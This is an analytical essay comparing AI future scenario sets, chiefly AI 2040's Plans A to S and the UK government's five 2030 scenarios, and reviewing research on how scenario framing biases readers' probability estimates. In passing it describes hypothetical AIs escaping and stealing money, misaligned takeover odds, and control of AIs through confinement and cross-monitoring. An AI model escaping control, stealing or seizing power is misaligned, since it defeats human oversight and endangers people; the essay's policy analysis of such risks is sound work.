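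Its main advice is to test policies against the whole set of scenarios and look for ones that hold up. The five takeaways are that AI may speed up its own development, disruption is likely, safety methods may not keep pace, power may concentrate in a few hands, and open innovation needs stronger defences. These are warnings about where to prepare more than instructions about what to enact. They can also conflict, since open models can limit the power of large companies but make misuse easier.

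For example, the test could be applied to a proposed ban on powerful open models. In A Bright Winter, the ban would remove alternatives that keep prices low. In Decentralised Mayhem, governments adopt a ban only after the attacks, and an earlier one might have prevented much of the damage. In the web version of Silicon Blackmail, an American ban that extends beyond the United States helps to trap Europe. Take-off again supports a ban, because terrorists plan a biological attack using an open model with its safeguards removed. An official who had read only Decentralised Mayhem would probably have missed the harm a ban could do to Europe.

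### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK government published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 to replace a set it had developed in 2023. More than 70 experts helped to build the original set. The team identified five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Because they did not vote on probability, a feature that appears in several scenarios is not necessarily likely.

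The new set uses the same method but has six uncertainties, because the team separated labour displacement from the adoption of AI. The six are capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each has a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, possible profiles. The government developed five of them.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Axes where it is high | Axes where it is low |
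|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Has slowed | Security | Capability, adoption, labour displacement |
| Open Frontier | Has slowed | Distribution | Capability, security, cooperation |
| Augmented Growth | Has continued | Security, cooperation | Labour displacement |
| Transformation Economy | Has continued | Adoption, security, labour displacement | Distribution, cooperation |
| Take-Off | Has accelerated rapidly | Capability, labour displacement | Security, cooperation, distribution |

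A high score is not always good, since a high score for labour displacement means more people lose work. Adding up the six scores would therefore not rank the scenarios from worst to best.

These names are calmer than those in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which included AI 'Wild West', AI Disappoints and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. "Disappoints" implies that slower progress would be a letdown, whereas Slow Burn describes the pace without implying whether it would be welcome.

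The UK government gives each of its scenarios a single outcome for 2030. In its Take-Off scenario, misaligned systems pose severe risks. The Centre for Future Generations' scenario of almost the same name branches only when it reaches 2030, depending on whether its AIs are aligned.

The UK government says its scenarios are neither predictions nor statements of policy, and it does not estimate their likelihoods or name a favourite. It adds that the real future will include elements of each scenario and could move from one to another. More than one scenario could be partly true, so their probabilities can't add up to 100 per cent as they can for the two results of the vote in *AI 2027*, where the committee can't vote both ways.

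Unlike the five stories, the accompanying findings include forecasts. The government expects AI capabilities to keep increasing, the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated and global competition to continue. The disclaimer about the stories does not apply to these claims.

### Premises instead of choices

The British scenarios leave out any policy response from the UK government so that officials can add their own. A team planning to retrain workers could test its programme against Slow Burn, where job losses stay within a few sectors, and then against Transformation Economy, where AI pushes people out of most tasks. In the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off, governments launch retraining programmes but find that AI could take over many of the new jobs within a year. A story with one set of premises would not show that a plan that looks sensible under slow progress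 may be nearly useless under fast progress.

The Centre for Future Generations writes many of Europe's responses into its scenarios. Readers can see one way a policy might interact with companies and foreign governments, which readers of the British scenarios have to work out themselves. But a Commission official who wants to test a different response must first remove the existing one and its consequences.

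With either approach, the official can't tell how much difference a policy makes unless someone compares the same future with and without it. Suppose that a ban on powerful open models would have the following results, given as invented scores out of ten.

| | Progress slows | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 5 | 6 |
| No ban | 8 | 2 |

A scenario with a decision branch might assume that progress takes off and show the ban succeeding (6 with the ban, 2 without). Its readers would learn what the ban changes when progress is fast, but not that it does harm when progress is slower. A set with assumption branches might leave out the ban and show the bottom row (8 if progress is slower, 2 if it takes off). Readers would see that openness is riskier when progress is fast, but not whether a ban would help.

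The choice depends on the four scores and on *p*, the probability that progress takes off. The ban has an expected score of 5 + *p* and no ban has 8 − 6*p*, so the ban is better only when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An official who refuses to estimate *p* can still choose the policy that avoids the worst result. Here that is the ban, which gives up some benefits if progress slows.

A fair test of cooperation would start from one situation, in either Diplomacy or Arms Race, and branch on whether the same governments accept or reject an agreement. Comparing the two scenarios is no substitute, because their events differ too. Diplomacy includes years of public anxiety, a working group on verification, and an AI that escapes and steals money. Arms Race includes stolen models and a crisis over Taiwan. Governments cooperate more in Diplomacy, but its better prospects could come from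 any of these differences.

One advantage of premises is that evidence can count against them while the story is still under way. In Plateau, progress has flattened further by late 2026 and general-purpose agents still struggle with long tasks. The UK government cites METR's finding that by February 2026 leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. METR's measure covers only one kind of work, at partial reliability, but the result makes Plateau's timetable hard to defend. Officials can give that slowdown less weight and still plan for a later one, as in the UK government's Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios.

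## AI 2040: one recommended plan and four alternatives

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, comes closer than the two earlier scenario sets to showing the same future with and without a policy. It has a single opening that runs to 2029, followed by five alternative continuations called Plans A, B, C, D and S. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A and describes it at far greater length than the others, though the launch post is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

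Plan A resembles the ending that the team had tried and failed to write for *AI 2027*, in which the US and China sign a treaty and enforce it by controlling computing power. Thomas Larsen led the new project and had the final say on its content. His five co-authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, sets out all five plans with the authors' odds. Hamamoto's company sells AI training and he wrote the guide with help from AI, but he reread the original in October and published a list of his earlier mistakes.

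### A choice for Washington in 2029

In the shared opening, Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election, when the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. Candidates try out increasingly dramatic promises, and in 2029 the US government must choose a course. Superintelligence would otherwise arrive in about 2030.

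The US government makes the choice in *AI 2040*, whereas a committee at one company made it in *AI 2027*. The government chooses before AI has taken over AI research, and the choice doesn't require anyone to have caught a particular system misbehaving. Alexander (2026) writes in *Introducing Plan A* that several "Mythos moments" convince the government that it has lost control of events. The phrase refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had drawn a response from the White House earlier in 2026.

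The earlier date gives the president options the committee no longer had, such as spending a year counting chips before anyone resumes training. It also makes the decision harder to defend, since the president would be stopping a profitable industry over what its next systems might do.

This is a decision branch, but the US government cannot choose every plan by itself. Plans A and S need China's agreement, and China agrees in both. Plan C shows what might happen without that agreement. The president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to companies, China and other governments, but the talks fail. A president who set out to follow Plan A could therefore end up in Plan C.

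One reader commented under the launch post that a sixth option was missing, a government takeover of the AI companies. He argued that candidates would try to outdo one another's promises and that a takeover is the simplest one to make. The objection is partly fair. In Plan B the major American labs do merge into one project that the president ultimately controls, but the purpose is to beat China. The reader meant a takeover that would make a deal with China easier, because he doubted that a government could sign one while private companies still owned the technology.

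### Plan A, from the deal to 2040

The American president proposes ending the race and China accepts, although neither trusts the other. Their first checks are crude. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training pauses. Companies can keep running their existing models, while devices in the data centres confirm that nobody is training new ones. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing power. Most other countries join too, forming a group called the Consortium.

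Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. The Consortium slows down whenever safety requires it. Companies publish almost all their AI research, so that rivals and auditors can see how each model is trained and warn of any dangers. Dozens of companies in many countries then catch up with the leaders. The Consortium also tries to progress mostly through larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread.

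The threat behind the deal, which AI 2040 calls mutually assured compute destruction, also comes from the last principle. China builds new data centres in Canada and the United States builds some in Mongolia, so each country's sites are within easy reach of the other. If the deal collapsed, the US and Canada would try to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips there first. The US would likewise destroy its own chips in Mongolia. Whoever broke the deal would lose a lot of computing power without anyone having to attack a city.

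In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field and the Consortium stops making it more capable. Alexander explains that safety at that level depends mainly on control. The AIs work in data centres that they could not escape even if they wanted to, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Researchers use the pause to work out how to make AIs trustworthy. By 2040 they have succeeded, regulators relax the limits and the world starts to build superintelligence.

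The economy would still change quickly during Plan A's slowdown. By Hamamoto's account of the current text, the American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, and each adult receives $45,000 that year from fees on computing power and robots. The payment reaches about $1 million by 2035. The share of people with jobs falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038. The length of the delay depends on which page is used for comparison. In the launch post, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, but in Plan D it arrives in early 2031.

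Plan A is reversible for about a decade, until people in 2040 hand so many institutions and so much equipment to AIs that they could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to. Nobody could correct a mistake after that, so whether this is a good ending depends on whether the researchers were right about alignment.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The main text follows Plan A year by year, and more than a dozen supplements cover topics such as verification and economics. The other four plans have shorter chapters in an appendix to the PDF, two of which end by referring readers to *AI 2027*.

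| Plan | What the United States does | Where the story ends | What the authors think of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | Superintelligence in 2040 | Recommended |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | A choice in 2031 between trusting the AIs and moving towards war | Even done well, much worse than A or S |
| C | Lets the leading lab spend some of its lead on safety | The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Better than D but still bad |
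| D | Races at nearly full speed, with at least 1 per cent of resources for safety | The race ending of *AI 2027* | "Atrocious" |
| S | Seeks a worldwide halt to frontier AI development | A moratorium that covers 99 per cent of AI computing power by the end of 2030 | Possibly better than A, but likely to break down |

Under Plan B, the US offers access to the best AI to countries that join its coalition and follow its rules, and treats those that refuse as adversaries. But it won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres, so nobody can check whether it follows the rules too. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage as each side fears the other will get ahead. AI 2040 also warns that a government could easily adopt the sabotage without the slowdown, which would combine the dangers of Plan D with an earlier conflict.

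In Plan D the labs automate their research and race one another, and call this "responsible scaling". "AI 2040" gives three reasons for rejecting the plan: the labs would probably lose control of their AIs, a chief executive or president who kept control could become a dictator, and other powers might go to war before America got too far ahead. One of the six authors disagrees with the first reason and puts the chance of losing control at about 40 per cent.

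Plan S is the simplest. A new president declares that nobody should build a god, China agrees, and governments ban research into better algorithms. Companies still sell access to existing models. Secret projects appear in many places, but AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

The pointer from Plan C leads to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the American AI is aligned and people keep control. Lifland gives Plan C only a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, so by his estimate this ending shows the less likely result. The pointer from Plan D leads to a takeover, which he thinks is 75 per cent likely under that plan.

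Lifland gives these figures in the supplement "Comparing Possible Plans", which also includes C+, a plan with no chapter. C+ would slow American companies by law for at least two months, without sabotaging China. Plan A does have some written failures. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the plan considers versions in which China cheats aggressively or regulators approve flawed arguments that a system is safe.

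### What the authors recommend and what they predict

The AI Futures Project presents putting Plan A into practice as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. This is clearer than the scattered disclaimers on *AI 2027*, which left readers unsure how to interpret most of the characters' choices. On the Lawfare podcast, host Kevin Frazier joked that he would love to assume that every policy idea came to fruition, and Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario basically did this.

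Alexander, who wrote some of the text but speaks only for himself, distinguishes between America and other countries. The writers assume that America acts wisely, but other governments have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when it suits them. Even with both rules, some parts of the plot are hard to classify.

| Part of the plot | Hoped for or expected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
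| The US proposes a verified deal in 2029 | Hoped for | The authors assume good American decisions |
| China accepts | Expected, if the US proposes it | China shares the same fears and is losing the race |
| The American economy grows by 50 per cent in 2032 | Expected, with a lot of uncertainty | It comes from the authors' economic model |
| People outside the US get a far smaller payment than Americans | Expected but not approved of | The authors call it "a concession to political reality" |
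| Superintelligence soon follows the 2040 handover | Neither | Alexander says this is for "narrative flow" |

The last row concerns the date in the title. Alexander would happily wait until 2100 if the AIs of 2040 said they needed that long to be sure. A reader could reasonably take 2040 as the date by which the team wants superintelligence, or expects researchers to have made it safe.

Richard Ngo helped to criticise and improve the plan while the team was writing it. His main complaint in the essay "Selective Optimism", as thezvi summarises it, is that Plan A is an optimistic forecast in which it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Many other readers had the same trouble. Ngo would also have removed the dates, because people fix on 2040 and miss the details, and he wanted a slower handover to AI. According to thezvi, the authors would also prefer a slower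 handover than the one in the plan they recommend.

Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Readers can look up a particular event there, but they have to suspect that it is ambiguous first. For example, someone who reads about the small payments to foreigners in the story might conclude that the team thinks Americans deserve most of the money, when it thinks the opposite. Marking each ambiguous event in the story would have reached more readers than a separate page.

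The problem has no good solution, according to thezvi, because any story must follow one path and balance hope against realism. He thinks that if the dates had been left out, critics would have complained about that instead. He is probably right about the dates, because a story about a ten-year delay can hardly do without them. His argument is a weaker answer to Ngo's main point, since a writer can follow a single path and still explain why each turn is there.

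A detailed story can also look more rigid than intended. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that this way of preparing fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the opposite is true and that he seriously misdescribed the proposal. The AI 2040 team quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, but a reader who sees exact prices for robot permits may not guess how much of the plan the team would be willing to change.

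### Scenario scrutiny at work

AI 2040 presents its plan as a story partly to put the plan through scenario scrutiny. The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test, and that people seldom try it because they have little reason to. Testing a policy they like may expose problems with it, and testing a rival's policy takes a lot of work for a small gain in the argument.

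The treaty talks in Plan C show how the test works. The policy being tested is that the US should agree with China to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, but should keep foreigners out of its data centres. A scenario writer has to work out China's response, which a prudent-sounding speech could leave out. In Plan C, China asks how it would know that American companies had stopped. The US has no good answer, and the talks collapse. The leading American lab pauses alone, its competitors catch up, and it soon starts again.

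The writer can repair the policy by letting inspectors in, as Plan A does, but the next scene has to deal with the chips they cannot find. In the scenario, about 1 per cent of sales have no traceable destination, mostly because smugglers kept no records. Investigators find half of these chips with the help of satellite images, and governments offer money and legal amnesty for the rest. Alexander puts the untraced share at 1.5 per cent. The team estimates, he reports, that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn these chips into a decisive advantage, so the repaired treaty has a deadline that the original sentence did not.

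Another scene has to show what happens if a government leaves the truce. Without some deterrent, it would keep all the data centres it had built during the truce, so the plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. This requires Canadians to agree. Kyle Corbitt, quoted by thezvi, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030, particularly if the reason is that Canada is an easy target. Thezvi does not think this would be especially hard if the money were good enough.

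By the end of this exercise, the policy has inspectors, a deadline and a problem involving Canada. Supporters and critics can argue about each of these, which they could not do when the policy was only a sentence in a speech. But the method has no rule for when to stop, so a plan can pass simply because its author stops asking questions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no actual procedures for making decisions. If American regulators think a new model is safe and Chinese regulators do not, readers need to know who decides, or at least what happens while the regulators disagree.

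A member of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to include and preferred to let governments handle such cases as they came up. He argued that even a loose arrangement of open research and mutual deterrence would be a big improvement on the present, and he invited critics to propose something better. This is a fair defence of the recommendation, but it means the team has not fully tested a step where the deal could fail.

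The team deliberately assumed that the US government would act wisely, which also limits the test. Plan A can show whether the policy would work if the US adopted it, but it offers much less evidence that the US would do so.

### The authors' odds

The authors are pessimistic on that question. Hamamoto gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen, and Lifland's estimates of what would follow if the US attempted it from early 2029. Takeoff here means the time between an AI that can automate coding and one that could take over the world.

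| Plan | Chance that it happens | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–15% | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B | 8–15% | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | 8–25% | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C | 10–20% | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D | 25–50% | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

All five authors think Plan D is the most likely, with estimates ranging from 25 per cent (Lifland) to 50 per cent (Larsen), so it is effectively the default path, though not labelled as such. Lifland says he is very unsure of his precise figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

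The last two columns are conditional forecasts, which are easy to misread. In July, Hamamoto himself reported 42 per cent as the team's chance of success. He corrected this in October, because the figure is one author's estimate of the chance of a great future if the US tries Plan A. Multiplying it by the 3 to 15 per cent chance that the plan happens gives roughly 1 to 6 per cent for the happy ending that takes up most of the scenario.

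Plan A's authors also consider it dangerous. Their individual estimates of the chance that it avoids a misaligned takeover range from 70 to 81 per cent, so each of them sees at least a 19 per cent chance of one. If 42 of every 100 attempts lead to a great future and 72 avoid a takeover, 30 avoid a takeover but still turn out disappointing. The story's main line shows none of this risk, as the researchers solve alignment and the handover works.

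Kokotajlo and Greenblatt agree much less about racing. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10 per cent chance of avoiding takeover, and Greenblatt gives it 55. Both estimates for Plan A are between 70 and 81 per cent, so Kokotajlo must think it improves the odds over Plan D by at least 60 percentage points, and Greenblatt by at most 26. They recommend the same plan, but Greenblatt has less reason to accept large sacrifices for it.

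Recommending something so unlikely can still make sense. By Lifland's figures, moving the US from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 32 percentage points, while moving it from D to C raises it by 10. A campaign for Plan A would be worth as much as a campaign for Plan C even if it were slightly less than a third as likely to succeed. This assumes that a failed campaign does no harm. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Greenblatt argues that partial or poorly executed versions of Plan A would still help.

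Governments might also adopt the plan and then abandon it. In a reply to a reader, a member of the team estimated that the deal had about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or badly weakening before 2040. He gave a secret project only around a 10 per cent chance of matching top human experts undetected in that time. The team therefore worries more about the deal's political weakness than about hidden chips, although both critics and supporters have discussed the chips at length.

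### Plan A or a shutdown

If deals are so fragile, a permanent halt looks even harder to maintain, and this is the main argument in AI 2040 against Plan S. AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, partly because it is simpler and so harder for well-meaning regulators without expertise to spoil. But AI 2040 expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse "within a decade or so into another dangerous race". Researchers would have had only old models to study during the shutdown, so the new race would start with less progress on safety.

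Alexander supports this with examples from arms control. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before they expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make a halt harder to police over time, until someone could train a dangerous AI on the hardware of a university department. The longer the world waits for AI to become safe, the longer it also lives with other dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

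Rough arithmetic supports the first argument. If the deal in Plan A had a 50% chance of surviving its first ten years, a halt with the same yearly risk would have a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and a 12.5% chance of lasting 30. But a treaty's yearly risk of collapse might fall as inspectors gain experience, and START lasted much longer than Plan A needs to.

Nate Soares of MIRI, in comments that thezvi reproduces, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people and AIs who study alignment together to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he fears that people would go ahead anyway. He still thinks Plan A could be useful because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan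 S.

Soares and AI 2040 therefore disagree about what the extra research would achieve. If AIs as good as top experts can help to solve alignment, a halt wastes years they could spend doing so. If their answers would be persuasive but wrong, those years of research would make people more confident and the final handover more dangerous. The 2035 pause would be a natural time to find out which is true, but by then the world would depend on AI for most of its work and income, so leaders would find it much harder to stop than in 2029.

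The two plans would also fail in different ways. By 2034 in Plan A, the world has computing power equal to 60 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Tom Davidson, another critic the team thanks, calls this kind of build-up "dry tinder", because a race that began after the deal broke down would use far more hardware. AI 2040 answers that each side would destroy the other's data centres first, or force it to destroy its own. So a breakdown in Plan A is safer than one in Plan S only if the deterrent works or the extra safety research has already succeeded.

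One reader suggested a tougher Plan S, in which governments destroy many of the existing chips along with the factories and machines that make new ones. A member of the team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips could give its owner a real advantage if everyone else had given up their chips, whereas it would matter little in Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more. He wasn't sure how this would turn out.

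Lifland's table does not settle the dispute, because it has no row for Plan S. He lists Plan S first among the plans that might compete with Plan A, but he gives figures only for the plans that the authors consider much worse. Readers who already accept the need for a deal with China have to rely on the arguments to decide which deal to seek.

### Whether the two governments would agree

Critics who find the deal implausible are less interested in the choice between A and S, since both need China's consent. Alexander reports that the team spent more time on that consent than on almost anything else. He argues that China shares America's fears about losing control of AI and that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind.

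Yishan, one of the critics in thezvi's collection, thinks China might accept equality with America but would reject a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another critic, Prakash, adds that America would insist on staying ahead. Yishan's objection has some force, because Plan A gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's computing power and robots, China 20 per cent, and everyone else the remaining 45. Both countries raise the limit on AI capability together, which is the tie Alexander describes, so China's AIs would be as capable as America's but there would be far fewer of them.

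Thezvi concedes that terms acceptable to both sides would be difficult to find, but he notes that peace treaties often involve concessions that looked impossible beforehand, and that the lockdowns and cash payments of the COVID-19 pandemic would have sounded absurd a few months earlier. These examples show that a crisis can change what governments will accept, but not that it would push both governments towards the same agreement at the same time. A frightening AI incident could just as well lead to Plan B. Kokotajlo offers a more modest defence, which is that he thinks it worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

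Other criticism concerns a premise that all five plans share. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observed that superintelligence arrives by 2040 in every version unless the world makes an enormous effort to stop it. He would side with Plan A's opponents if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would lean towards supporting it if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he is confident of neither. *AI 2040* does little to help him decide, because it has no branch in which progress is slow and the deal turns out to have been an expensive mistake. Thezvi, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that people who doubt this should not support Plan A.

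*AI 2040* puts the international deal before any serious American regulation, but in August 2026 its authors wrote that it may be better to start at home and expand later. According to Hamamoto's summary, they reason that slowing American labs would also slow China, which would have fewer advanced models to copy and fewer algorithms to steal. Their options include a temporary pause and a rule that only models at least nine months old may automate AI research. When Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, he asked for more transparency and for labs to spend perhaps 10 per cent of their computing power on AI research, down from around half. Both requests concern what Congress could do before 2029, in the part of the story that all five plans share.

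## What the number, names and order of endings tell readers

*AI 2040* gives most of its pages to Plan A, although its authors put the plan's chance of happening at 15 per cent or less. A reader who skips the supplements may never see that figure, and would have to judge the plan's chances from features such as the number of plans, the detail in each, their names and which comes last. Psychologists have studied how such features affect people's judgments of car trouble, the weather, stock prices and war. None of the experiments below used AI scenarios, so applying their findings here is an inference.

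### Endings that the authors leave out

A fault tree is a chart of the ways something could go wrong. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the task. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and divided them among the branches. Some saw the full tree and others a version with three branches missing. Anyone who noticed the gap should have assigned the trips delayed by the missing causes to "all other problems".

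| Who saw the tree | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from people who saw the full tree, including 13 other mechanics. The first group of students with a pruned tree should have moved 39 percentage points to "other" but moved only about six. They gave most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system, which were still listed. In a second study, people with a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

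The mechanics adjusted for about two-fifths of what was missing, compared with a sixth for students who saw the same tree. That is a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. With only 16 mechanics, the gap could be due to chance, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by omissions, though they still adjusted too little.

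*AI 2027* has two endings and no branch for all other outcomes. If its readers behave like the students, they will give too little probability to futures such as a Chinese victory or a slowdown that fails. Readers who follow AI closely should do somewhat better. If most of the missing futures are bad, disaster of any kind may also seem less likely than it would with a fuller set of endings.

Some of this may be sensible trust. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for the effect, which are roughly that the missing causes don't come to mind (availability), that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), and that they assume whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The last assumption is reasonable if an expert drew the tree to show the most likely faults. It would mislead readers of the Centre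 for Future Generations, whose team left out futures with little misuse of open models even though it did not think them unlikely. A line under the last ending giving a rough probability for "something else" would help readers who make this assumption.

Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch into two, which made people think the problem it described was more important. A scenario writer can do the same by accident. If disaster appears as a war, a dictatorship and an extinction, while success appears once, readers may give disaster more weight than if the writer had presented disaster as a single ending.

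### How many endings there are

This result is an instance of partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked about the same event in two ways. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no. "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might start from a probability of one-half in the first case and one-seventh in the second.

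The original samples were small. In one study, 42 people estimated the chance that the hottest day would fall on a weekday. Their average estimate was 61 per cent when the wording suggested two possibilities and 72 per cent when it suggested seven days, five of them weekdays. In another, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the chance that a job applicant would get an offer. Their median estimate was 40 per cent with two possibilities in mind and 23 per cent with many, so the effect remained even when people had some relevant information.

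In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They gave 300 people the two-way wording throughout and the other 303 the many-way wording.

| Event | Starting points if all possibilities are equal | Average with two-way wording | Average with many-way wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% or 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
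| Michigan wins a lacrosse title contested by seven teams | 50% or 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 50% or 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| An applicant gets one of ten jobs offered to 100 people | 50% or 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

Every difference is in the predicted direction, but the IBM difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the lacrosse difference passed only one of two tests. The weekday question is the most useful because the many-way wording was predicted to raise the estimate, and it did. If listing many possibilities simply made people more doubtful, the estimate would have fallen.

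Ding and Feldman concluded the replication was mostly successful. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a page in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Both descriptions are fair, since by the replicators' classification only one of eleven effect sizes matched the original, seven were smaller and three showed no effect. Espinosa (2025), who handled the peer review, also describes support for most of the scenarios, with weaker effects, in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*.

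The replication most clearly failed to reproduce the effect on choice. Participants could take $10 for certain or $50 if IBM's shares rose most. In the original study, 23 per cent took the gamble with the two-way wording and 11 per cent with the other. In the replication, the figures were 21 and 24 per cent, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. The original researchers paid some participants according to their choices, while the replicators paid everyone a fixed fee.

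Wording did not affect the gamble, perhaps because most people would have refused it either way. It pays on average only if IBM has more than a one in five chance, and the median estimates in the replication were 10 and 5 per cent. A reader's view of AI policy could be just as insensitive to their estimate of the risk. Someone who would support a treaty to avoid a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe will support it whether the scenarios leave them thinking the risk is 15 or 30 per cent.

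Fox and Clemen looked at people who judge probabilities as part of a formal decision analysis. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), they found that estimates lean towards equal odds for whatever events the analyst has listed. They suppose that a typical person starts from equal odds and then adjusts too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment of this kind as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief about all the events. For a set of endings, a simple version is

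estimate = λ(1/n) + (1 − λ)p

Here n is the number of endings the reader has in mind, and p is the probability the reader would give an ending on the evidence alone. The weight λ runs from 0, for a reader who ignores the number of endings, to 1, for a reader who ignores the evidence. The table sets p to 0.1 and uses two illustrative values of λ.

| Endings in the set | Estimate if λ = 0.15 | Estimate if λ = 0.5 |
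|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With λ at 0.5, a writer could cut the estimate for an ending from 0.30 to 0.10 by adding eight others, without changing a word of the ending itself. The replication gives a rough check on whether a λ of 0.5 is realistic. Dividing the difference between the average estimates by the difference between the starting points gives a λ of about 0.04 for the IBM question, 0.15 for Sunday, 0.31 for the job and 0.47 for the weekday, so 0.5 is at the top of the range. These values may be too low, because some participants probably ignored the wording and divided up the possibilities in their own way.

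A reader's estimate for a class of endings, such as good ones, depends on that class's share of the set. Suppose the evidence alone suggests a 0.2 chance of a good future, and λ, the weight the reader gives to the share, is 0.5. The estimate rises to 0.35 if half the endings are good, whether that is one of two or five of ten, but only to 0.225 if one in four is good, as at Mont Fleur. Writing ten endings therefore does little to correct a reader's optimism if they come in pairs with one good and one bad, as most of the Centre for Future Generations' ten roughly do.

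The n in the formula should also be the number of possibilities the reader counts, which may differ from the number on the contents page. The UK government's set has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. Take-Off therefore starts with a probability of one-fifth if the reader counts scenarios, or one-third if the reader counts rates of progress.

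Asking for a range instead of a single number does not solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability, and the number of possibilities influenced their answers there too.

Readers may also spread effort across the options they see. Ding and Feldman describe an earlier experiment in which people chose from four types of sweets in three bowls, and how the experimenters divided the types among the bowls influenced what people took. One later team found no such effect with children and adults, while Li and Feldman reported a successful replication. If the effect carries over to scenarios, a ministry that receives five may divide its planning budget into five roughly equal parts, even if one scenario deserves half of it. Advice to test a policy against a whole set of scenarios has the same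 weakness if officials weight each one equally.

### Detail and plausibility

Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often think it does. If the extra detail makes an event more like what people expect, they can judge the whole more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

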